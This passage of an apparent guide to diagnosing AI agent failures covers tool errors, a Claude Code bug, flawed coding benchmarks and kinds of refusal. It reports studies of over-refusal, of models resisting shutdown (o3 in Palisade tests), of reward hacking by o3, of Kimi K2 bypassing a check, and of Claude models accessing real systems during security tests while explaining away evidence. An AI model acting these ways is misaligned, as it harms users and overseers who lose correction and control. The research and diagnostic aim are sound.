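I know of no fault-injection result that isolates this error, but Kaynar and colleagues provide a rough upper limit.

A retry after a timeout, network error or locked database had a 50% chance of working, and every task had another route to the answer. Yet 25% to 39% of these runs ended as honest failures. Some of those agents may have retried without success, so the share that gave up too soon is probably lower. Kraishan's 26.8% is also only indirect evidence, because an agent can report a problem with a working tool and still keep using it.

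A developer can repeat the agent's call, but a success doesn't prove that the tool was working the first time. The tool's own logs are better evidence. Permission errors are even harder to diagnose, because a denial may come from a deliberate rule or a wrong setting. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers after a denial rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. In a real company, changing permissions might fix a mistake or break a security rule.

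### A bug that looked like forgetfulness

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive and was choosing odd tools. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that others felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

Anthropic eventually traced the problems to three changes, described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One was a pipeline fault. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model continued working, but with less and less record of why it had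 done anything.

To a user, this looked like a model that had stopped following the conversation. But some users also reached their usage limits faster than expected, which a misunderstanding wouldn't explain. The deletions had also stopped the software from reusing stored input, and Anthropic believes this is why those users reached their limits early.

The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. The reasoning was missing from the model's input, so a record of the exact input at each turn probably would have revealed the fault, which a trace of the visible messages would not have shown.

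The other two changes worked as designed but made the model perform worse. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March, and on 16 April it told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. It later reversed both. Since each change affected different users at different times, the complaints together looked like a general decline.

A similar mixture had occurred in 2025. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping infrastructure bugs, one of which sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Each bug caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports didn't point to one cause. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified the causes by 12 September, more than two weeks after one of the bugs began corrupting output.

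### When the verdict is wrong

Sometimes the agent and its tools both work, and the test that grades them is at fault. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads each problem's description and changes the code, then hidden tests grade the result. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

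They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, even if the other 362 problems have no flaws. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so it rejected valid solutions that used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For example, one problem's tests covered three bugs, but its description covered only one of them.

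OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents with a human reviewer judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The agents could explore the surrounding code, which helped them tell missing details from ones a model could reasonably infer.

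Flawed tests can also pass incomplete solutions. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common label was tests that checked too little, while the review by AI agents gave a figure of 4.1%. A model can also pass an unfair test because it has seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled the name of an argument that the tests required but the description didn't.

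In conversational benchmarks, the simulated user is another possible source of a wrong verdict. *τ²-Bench*, a 2025 successor to τ-bench, divides the simulated user's errors into harmless ones and task-critical ones, which prevent even a perfect agent from succeeding. Estimates of how often simulated users go wrong vary widely. Annotators for *τ-Knowledge* (2026) found task-critical errors in 4 of 194 conversations, or 2%. Reviewers for *AppWorld-UL* (2026) found errors in 4 of 312 replies, or 1.3%, but the rate per conversation could be higher. If errors were independent, about 12% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one.

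*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) reports a much higher failure rate. A standard simulated user failed to complete 137 of 500 workflows, even though the assistant chose the right tool 99.98% of the time. The simulated user often skipped steps or tried them out of order. With a better simulation method, only 34 workflows failed. Longer tasks probably give a simulated user more chances to lose track of its instructions.

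Changing the simulated user can also change an agent's score. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent averaged between 0.644 and 0.796, depending on which model played the user. When the user strayed from its goal, the agent's success rate was 52 points lower. The simulated user's most common error was revealing information too early, but this lowered the success rate by only 4 points, so it is hard to detect from the score.

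Real users cause failures too. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that agents working with people on τ²-Bench tasks succeeded 61% of the time, or 75% when failures due to the user or the test environment are excluded. A language model assigned the causes, and a researcher changed only 1 of its 100 labels in the third round of checks. But the researcher could see the model's labels, so their agreement wasn't independent.

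In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), users were the main source of failure in 62.2% of failed conversations with people. When the users were simulated, agents were responsible for 48.9% of failures, a substantially larger share than with people. A developer who diagnoses only simulated conversations may therefore blame the agent too often.

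## Was the task refused, blocked or impossible?

An agent that replies "I can't help with that" may be unable to do the task or forbidden to do it. It may also have mistaken a harmless request for a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which resembles a request for help with violence but only asks how to stop a program.

### Five outcomes

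Suppose a programmer asks a company's support agent to kill a frozen Python process on a server, and the agent replies "I can't help with that." There are five possible explanations:

| Outcome | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines under a policy | The company's instructions forbid the agent to stop anything on this server | Explain the rule or change it |
| A filter blocks the request or reply | A separate classifier flags the word "kill" and withholds the answer | Correct the filter, if no rule covers the request |
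| The ability is missing | The agent has no tool for running commands | Add the tool, or tell the programmer which command to run |
| The model wrongly believes the ability is missing | The agent has a command-line tool but replies as if it didn't | Describe the tool more clearly, or train the model to use it |
| The model misreads the request | The agent takes "kill" to mean violence | Improve the model's interpretation |

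The misreading counts as misread intent, although the reply looks like a policy refusal. The false belief about the tool is an execution error, because the agent understood the request and nothing blocked it. An agent can also be wrong about its permissions, for example by applying a rule about live servers to a test server.

A developer can check most of these explanations without asking the model. The list of tools the harness gave the model shows whether the ability was missing. To test for a misreading, the developer can rerun the request several times, changing only "kill" to "stop". If the agent now does the task, the wording probably caused the refusal. But the original wording may have triggered a filter, or the new wording may have got a forbidden request past a rule, so the developer still has to check the filter's log and the rules.

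Adding a justification is a less reliable test. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), a study of small models in criminal law, found that invoking legal authority could increase refusals, and it cites similar results for explicit authorization in cybersecurity. More capable models may react differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. If the programmer adds "I'm authorized to kill it" and the agent refuses again, the second refusal doesn't show that a rule forbids the task.

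### "Cannot" and "should not"

The distinction between refusals based on inability and refusals based on a rule comes from *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), which divides the two groups into 16 categories. The "should not" categories include the developer's instructions, the law, dangerous information, intellectual property, privacy, and sexual or offensive content. In the "cannot" group, the model may lack a skill or a channel, such as the ability to produce images, or the request may make no sense or leave out information.

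One of the "cannot" categories is missing context, as when a user asks a model to fix a program without supplying the code. The user can resolve this ambiguity with one more message. A classifier that reports only "cannot" would group such requests with failures that no message could fix.

Von Recum and colleagues collected refusals from public chat logs and training data. One person labelled each of 8,650 examples, starting from a label suggested by GPT-4o. Four people then independently relabelled 501 of these examples without seeing the earlier labels. All four agreed on a single category for only 27% of them. The selection favoured unusual examples, so agreement on typical refusals would probably be higher.

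The best classifier, a simple statistical model that used numerical representations of the text, matched the most common human label 52.47% of the time. Mistral Large, the best language model tested, matched it 52.10% of the time, and a smaller classifier based on BERT matched it 37.00% of the time. Random guessing would match it 6% to 8% of the time. Many errors were between similar categories, such as legal compliance and dangerous information, so telling "cannot" from "should not" is probably easier than these figures suggest.

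Some errors are hard to avoid because a refusal can have two reasons. A text-only model asked for an obscene picture both cannot and should not comply. Other refusals came without a reason, so the annotators had to infer one from the request. Data on refusals based on a developer's own rules was also scarce, because public datasets rarely include the developer's instructions. Von Recum and colleagues left this category out when they trained their classifiers, although the company's rule about its server would fall under it.

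Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, used fewer categories and newer models. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. In 77% of cases the model replied but didn't do the task, and in another 2% a filter blocked the request. Of the refusals the models wrote themselves, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited a policy and 1% cited inability. The 1% figure is weak evidence of how often models cite inability in everyday use, because the researchers chose requests for their harmfulness, not their difficulty.

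A judge model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the human label for the reason in 72 of 77 cases (93.5%), with a kappa of 0.86. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 52%, since there were only four possible labels and all the requests were harmful. The judge also classifies the model's stated reason, which may not be the real one. An agent that misreads "kill" would probably give an ethical reason, and an agent that overlooks its command-line tool would say it can't do the task. The judge could label both replies correctly without revealing either mistake.

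Models also differ in how often they explain their refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Models sometimes refused a task and then did it anyway, or agreed to it and then didn't do it, so Li, Wang and colleagues judged compliance by what the reply delivered.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal is a model's rejection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Two common tests for it are XSTest, with 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful. According to the XSTest paper, a main cause is that models overreact to individual words.

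*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses both tests. A judge model labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of replies with either refusal label. This rate doesn't show why the model refused. *RefusalBench* (2026), which compares 19 models on biology prompts, also counts empty replies and replies blocked by a provider's filter as refusals, so a model could have a high refusal rate because of the filter.

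There is now a large difference between what models refuse and what filters block. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary caveats. Anthropic described over-refusal as very low for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and as rare for Fable 5.1 in September. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, however, Claude Sonnet 5 refused more harmless requests than Sonnet 4.6, though it also refused malicious ones much more reliably. The companies tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 without the filters used in their products.

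Fable 5 looked very different in tests with the filters on. When its filter blocked a request, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, over 95% of sessions had no switch to Opus. These figures are compatible if most users rarely ask about the blocked subjects.

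Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. When the filter blocks a biology question, the first score depends on Opus's answer and the second counts the block as a failure, so neither shows whether Fable could have answered.

Anthropic later cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In September, the filters for Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding work than those for Fable 5, though more than those for Opus 5.

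Some blocks on harmless work are deliberate, so they aren't false positives. Anthropic uses that term for blocks on requests that the filter isn't meant to stop. Fable 5.1's filter deliberately blocks searches for security flaws in compiled programs, even though some people have innocent reasons to look for them. For those people, the block is a policy refusal, and only a change of policy or special access would help. If the filter blocks the request to kill a Python process, that is a pipeline fault, because no rule covers the request. Retraining the model wouldn't fix it.

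### What the interface returns

Developers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which sends back the reply together with some status information. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of its current documentation, describes three kinds of refusal in the Claude API:

| What happened | What the developer receives |
|---|---|
| A filter intervened | A successful response (code 200) with the stop reason "refusal", a policy category and a short explanation |
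| The request failed an input or copyright check | An error with code 400 |
| The model itself declined | An ordinary text reply |

A developer who monitors only error rates will miss a filter block, because it counts as a successful response. The stop reason is good evidence that a filter intervened, and the category indicates which policy it applied, but neither proves that the request broke the policy. Spokes Wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026), a set of notes on the documentation, warns that harmless work can also trigger the filters.

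An ordinary text reply is consistent with any of the other four outcomes. The API doesn't separately indicate whether the model followed a rule, lacked a tool, had a false belief about a tool or misread the request. To tell these apart, the developer needs the instructions, the list of tools and the rest of the trace.

The name of the signal can mislead. The sample code in Anthropic's *Stop reasons* prints "The model declined this request" when it receives "refusal", although a separate classifier made the decision. A developer who copies this code will have logs that attribute the classifier's decisions to the model.

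After the filter blocks a message, later requests in the same conversation will keep failing until the developer removes or rewrites that message. If the programmer's next question is about the weather and the filter blocks that too, the cause is the earlier message. Developers can avoid showing a refusal by sending the request to another Claude model, but then they need to record which model wrote the answer, or they may attribute the second model's mistakes to the first.

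Blocks now come with more information than they used to. In September 2025, Anthropic told developers that a filter refusal came with no additional message. Some other interfaces separate the causes. For example, Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents with models from several providers, has different stop reasons for filtered content, a reply stopped by a guardrail, a refusal by a classifier and a normal end to the model's turn.

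These signals are useful only if the provider reports its interventions. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that safeguards against some work on developing advanced language models would operate without notice to the user, and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". A user who got a poor answer this way could easily have taken it for a misreading or an execution error. After widespread protest, Anthropic said that it would make the safeguards visible and admitted in a statement to Wired that "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

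### Whether to explain a refusal

An explanation helps the user decide what to do next. The programmer could reword a misread request, ask an administrator about a rule, or run the command themselves if the agent has no suitable tool. Explanations also help overseers, since von Recum and colleagues' annotators found unexplained refusals among the hardest to classify.

The argument against detailed explanations is that they may help people get around a rule. In one of Anthropic's security tests, an automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to a protected model. It learns when a filter has blocked it, and can then return to an earlier point and try something else. An explanation that identified the phrase that triggered the filter would presumably speed up this search. But the test doesn't compare brief explanations with detailed ones, so it doesn't show how much the extra detail would help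 an attacker.

Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, Claude may keep its reasons for not helping to itself when that seems prudent, but it "should be transparent about the fact that it isn't helping". The blogger thezvi quotes this passage in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* and thinks being open about holding back is a good rule for people too. The constitution also prohibits Claude from deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is doing its best. Fable 5's hidden safeguards would have given users much the same false impression.

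The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) description of how its models should behave, tells them to follow instructions except in categories that require a refusal or a "safe completion". In a safe completion, the model helps as far as the safety rules allow, for instance by explaining a dangerous subject in general terms without practical details. This is often more useful than a refusal, but it can make the cause of a failure harder to diagnose. A user who wanted details and got an overview may think the model misunderstood the question, unless the model mentions that it left something out.

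Studies suggest that people prefer a general answer to a flat refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared five responses: a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a change of direction, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance meant giving general information without practical steps or a phrase such as "I can't". Li, Wang and colleagues summarise the results as showing that people viewed direct refusals without an explanation more negatively than safe, general answers. They also cite a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues, in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them. However, *Let Them Down Easy!* says partial compliance creates an "illusion of compliance", so a response that people prefer can also hide why they didn't get what they asked for.

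A short explanation can avoid most of this conflict. An agent that says "You want me to stop the frozen program, but the rules for this server don't allow it" shows that it understood the request and that a rule blocks it, without suggesting a way around the rule. If the agent instead says "I have no tool for running commands", the developer can check this against the list of tools.

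## Did the model misunderstand, or did it knowingly go against the request?

Suppose the shop's agent cancels the order for the black bottle, and its reasoning reads, "They want the blue one, but cancelling closes the ticket faster." The shopper sees the same result as in the earlier misreading. But this agent understood the request, its tools worked, and no rule prevented it from doing what the shopper asked. It also made no execution error, since it did what it had planned.

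*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes mistakes from misalignment by what the AI system knew. A harmful action is a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead anyway.

A misunderstanding and a knowing violation need different remedies. In the post's example, a company catches its model deleting code that monitors the model's actions. If the model was only trying to speed up the program, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should prevent a repeat. If the model was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, so the company needs stronger and more expensive safeguards.

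An alarming action is weak evidence on its own that a model knowingly went against a request. The post lists ten such actions that had innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 received search results with false and damaging claims about Anthropic, its developer, and made up other results instead. This looked like deception, but on closer inspection, the model had taken the claims for a prompt injection (an attack hidden in the text that a model reads), and it had been trained to ignore such attacks.

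METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to have completed them. According to The Decoder, METR's May 2026 report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

Researchers mostly use three tests to tell a mistake from a knowing violation. They clarify the instruction and run the model again, ask the model afterwards whether it did what the user wanted, or read the reasoning it wrote at the time.

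### Clarifying the instruction

In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that their computer would soon shut down. Some models prevented the shutdown and finished the problems. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of the first 100 runs, and sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. One possible explanation was that the models had a drive to preserve themselves.

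Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler one. The models had instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and nothing told them which came first. The researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version:

| What the instructions said about shutdown | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
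| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

A model that first tried to save its answers counted as not complying, so the 7% doesn't mean that Gemini resisted shutdown in the other 93% of runs. o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in the two versions with an explicit priority and the version with a late shutdown.

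Some of Palisade's readers had raised the same objection, and Palisade had tested clearer wording. Resistance became less common but didn't disappear. One of OpenAI's coding models, codex-mini, still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when Palisade instructed it to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own setup and found them less effective than its own wording. It concluded that small changes in wording affect the models so strongly that this test can't show whether they also have a mild preference for self-preservation.

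A clarification that works doesn't prove that the original instruction was ambiguous. In the comments on the post, one critic argued that the models resisted because they had worked out that a shutdown would stop them from finishing. Telling the models explicitly which instruction takes priority would then override that motive without correcting any misunderstanding, and nobody can write an explicit instruction against every harmful action that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown to finish one assigned task differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the narrower motive is enough to explain the results. The critic considered the narrower motive a problem in itself, because a shutdown gets in the way of almost any task.

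The 84% figure is also hard to attribute to ambiguity alone. Those instructions required the model to comply, and most people would read that as an exception to the maths task. The remaining 16% of runs look more like misreadings. In 89% of those runs, the model considered in its reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of Palisade's results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

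If clarifying a request doesn't change what the model does, misunderstanding is a less likely explanation. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes programming and AI research tasks in which o3 exploited flaws in the scoring software instead of doing the work. On one task, METR added different instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs. It planned to do so in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences. An ambiguous request can't easily explain this, although METR allows that a model might treat such tasks as a game in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge.

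### Asking the model afterwards

In one run, o3 had to write a fast program but instead found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. When METR asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted, so it didn't just say "no" whenever METR asked.

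These answers show that o3 could recognise the violation, but not that it had considered the question while it was acting. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case where considering the question during the task made a difference. Kimi K2 Thinking was asked to write a prompt to improve another model's general ability to solve maths problems, but it often copied answers from the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the harness made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The investigators attributed the original behaviour to poor judgement.

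OpenAI has tried to make self-reports more reliable through training. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can write a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything the model was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and its contents don't affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a violation.

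In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard to ensure. It labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" anyway, then reported in its confession that the counts were wrong.

In tests designed to provoke violations, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess would be higher. If the model had broken an instruction in half of the cases, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

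Almost all of the misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This limits what a confession can reveal about a failed request. An agent that cancelled the order because it misread "cancel" would report that it had followed the instructions, and so would an agent that had actually followed them. Confessions are better at exposing violations the model can recognise afterwards.

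OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account, backed by evidence, is usually easier to produce than a false one that the judge would accept. This may not hold for a model that can predict what the judge will miss.

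### Reading the reasoning from the time

The reasoning a model writes before it acts can show what it was considering, without an investigator having to ask. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR built a classifier to look for plans to exploit the scoring in 2,752 past requests to o3. METR then read the reasoning in the 15 cases the classifier rated most suspicious and confirmed that o3 had reasoned about exploiting the scoring, in much the same terms as in its output.

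*If we had a misalignment warning shot* also shows how investigators can test an explanation that the reasoning suggests. Kimi K2 Thinking had to save a small change to a software library, but an automatic check blocked it because the library already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, Kimi got around the check, although the prompt didn't allow this. Its reasoning often contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

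The investigators first checked whether Kimi had misunderstood the task. As they reduced the number of errors, the workarounds became steadily rarer, which is consistent with Kimi avoiding effort. When they presented the situation in the third person, Kimi never said that the errors should stay, so it seems to have known what the task required.

The investigators then let Kimi choose how widely a reviewer would examine its work. If Kimi wanted to hide the workaround, it should have chosen a narrow review more often when it had used the workaround, but it didn't. The investigators concluded that Kimi was avoiding effort and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They acknowledge that Kimi might have recognised the test or found it confusing.

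The main weakness of this method is that models don't write down everything that influences them, and the reasons they do write down may be excuses. In 2026, Anthropic had to revise a diagnosis that relied too heavily on these written reasons.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that three Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional scenario. According to its prompt, it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look. Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", since the models had treated the real systems as part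 of the exercise.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems to the operational one: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic published a full assessment. The company judged the behaviour misaligned and admitted that it should not have relied only on what the models had said to make such strong claims about what they believed.

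Besides the open internet connection, most of the tests had another fault:

| Model | What else went wrong in the test | What the model stated | How it behaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nothing else known | The internet was simulated | Explained away evidence and continued |
| Internal research model | The test shut down its target partway through | The internet was a complete replica | Favoured evidence that let it continue, but eventually stopped |
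| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one | The target was real but part of the exercise | Hardly considered whether it had permission |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for abandoning the task didn't work | The systems belonged to the exercise | Tried to abandon the task eight times, but never questioned its permission |

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying. In its reasoning, the model generally called the internet a simulation. It once wrote that something "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later decided that it was probably in a simulation. To see whether the model could interpret the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each tool result in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment at only 1% of its actions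 during the run. By the test of available information, Mythos 5 had what it needed to reach the right conclusion.

The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reviews transcripts afterward. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the messages, tool calls and results.

Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when asked about its actions. Soon after it settled on its harmful plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in as many as 88% of its answers. Later in the run this fell to about 15%, and then close to zero for a long stretch. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question came as a private note that no operator would read, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56%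 of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

Anthropic also edited the record of the run and restarted the model from that point. When Anthropic added stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment was still about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped the original plan in every rerun, although in 22% of them the model then looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

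An instruction's position mattered as well as its clarity. A reminder to interact only with systems named in the task stopped the behavior in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next turn, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier. A developer who tried only the earlier placement might conclude that the model had misunderstood the scope of its task.

Tools that interpret a model's internal activity gave weaker evidence. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these, one of the tools produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. Anthropic doesn't treat this as decisive because the tool can produce false explanations.

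Opus 4.7 had a different false belief, that it was allowed to access the company's system. When Anthropic asked whether the target was a real company, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission for the access. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that it had none. In reruns, further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model interacted with the target. A notice forbidding access cut the rate from 69% to 23%, and a more forceful instruction cut it to zero. Clarification therefore worked, but the model could have raised the question of permission on its own, and did so in only 1.5% of reruns.

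The internal research model stopped after it recognised a real company's name, which Anthropic's July report treated as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It behaved better when it had a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, giving up in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

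### How the faults combined

The misconfiguration was a pipeline fault that made the models' false beliefs possible. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet. The prompt's false statement about internet access also made the models' initial mistake understandable, but they maintained their false beliefs through biased or careless reasoning. Mythos 5 explained away contrary evidence, and Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and then assumed it had permission.

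Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions when there was no misconfiguration. Anthropic noted in August that this happened in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

It is still unclear whether Mythos 5 knowingly went against its instructions. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The incident might count as a mistake under the definition in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, which requires knowledge. Anthropic applied a broader standard that covers biased reasoning and recklessness. This standard is more useful for choosing a remedy, because closing the internet connection would fix neither problem.

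Anthropic has therefore changed both its test environments and its training, which now includes more tasks that are impossible because of a legitimate obstacle. Models earn a reward on these tasks only by accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of the tasks out of the training for the final Mythos 5, partly because employees found the model more usable without them, and now considers that a mistake. A version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

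Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that someone is testing them. A simulated test alone can't settle this, since either cause would lead to fewer harmful actions.

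## What do a user's replies reveal about the cause?

Most of the tests so far require the trace, the tool logs or another run of the model. A developer who has only the chat can still look at what the user did after the failure. The developer can learn a lot about what went wrong from a reply such as "No, I meant the bottle", but very little if the user just closes the window.

### How users react

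*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* classifies turns by whether they advance the conversation, clear up an uncertainty or address a failure. The table applies the main categories to the shop and adds abandonment.

| Reaction | Example | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair: corrects the agent directly | "No, I meant the bottle" | Misread intent or an ambiguous request | The agent chose the bottle but entered the backpack's number |
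| Reformulation: repeats the request in other words | "Please change my black bottle to a blue one" | Misread intent | A refusal or a tool that timed out |
| Restart: makes the same request in a new session | The shopper opens a new chat and asks for the blue bottle again | A misunderstanding that the shopper gave up on correcting | A lost message or a frozen tool |
| Clarification: asks what the agent meant | "What does 'processed' mean?" | An unclear reply | A rule the shopper didn't know about |
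| Follow-up: asks for something more | "Can it arrive by Friday?" | The conversation is going well | A requirement the shopper forgot to mention |
| Abandonment: leaves without replying | The shopper closes the chat | Any failure | Success |

A repair is the most precise of these replies, because the developer can learn from it what the shopper had in mind. But it doesn't show whether the agent could have known this beforehand, so the developer still needs the test of available information to tell a misreading from an ambiguous request.

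### Corrections in real chats

*Rifts* looked for these reactions in three sets of English conversations. WildChat supplied 55,344, from users who got free access to OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Another 13,100 came from Bing Chat, a commercial service, and 490 came from MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person played the assistant.

Three of the researchers labelled 108 messages by hand. They disagreed mainly about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up, and reached an average kappa of 0.71 after discussing their labels and trying again. GPT-4o-mini labelled the rest. Its F1 score against the human labels, averaged across the kinds of turn, was 0.75. This test included only 10 repairs and 7 clarifications, so the model's accuracy on those two kinds is uncertain.

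Repairs and reformulations made up 23% of users' turns with the AI systems, compared with 7% with the human assistants. The split between repairs and reformulations is unclear, because the paper reports repairs at 18% but then describes a restart rate of 10.7% as higher than the repair rate.

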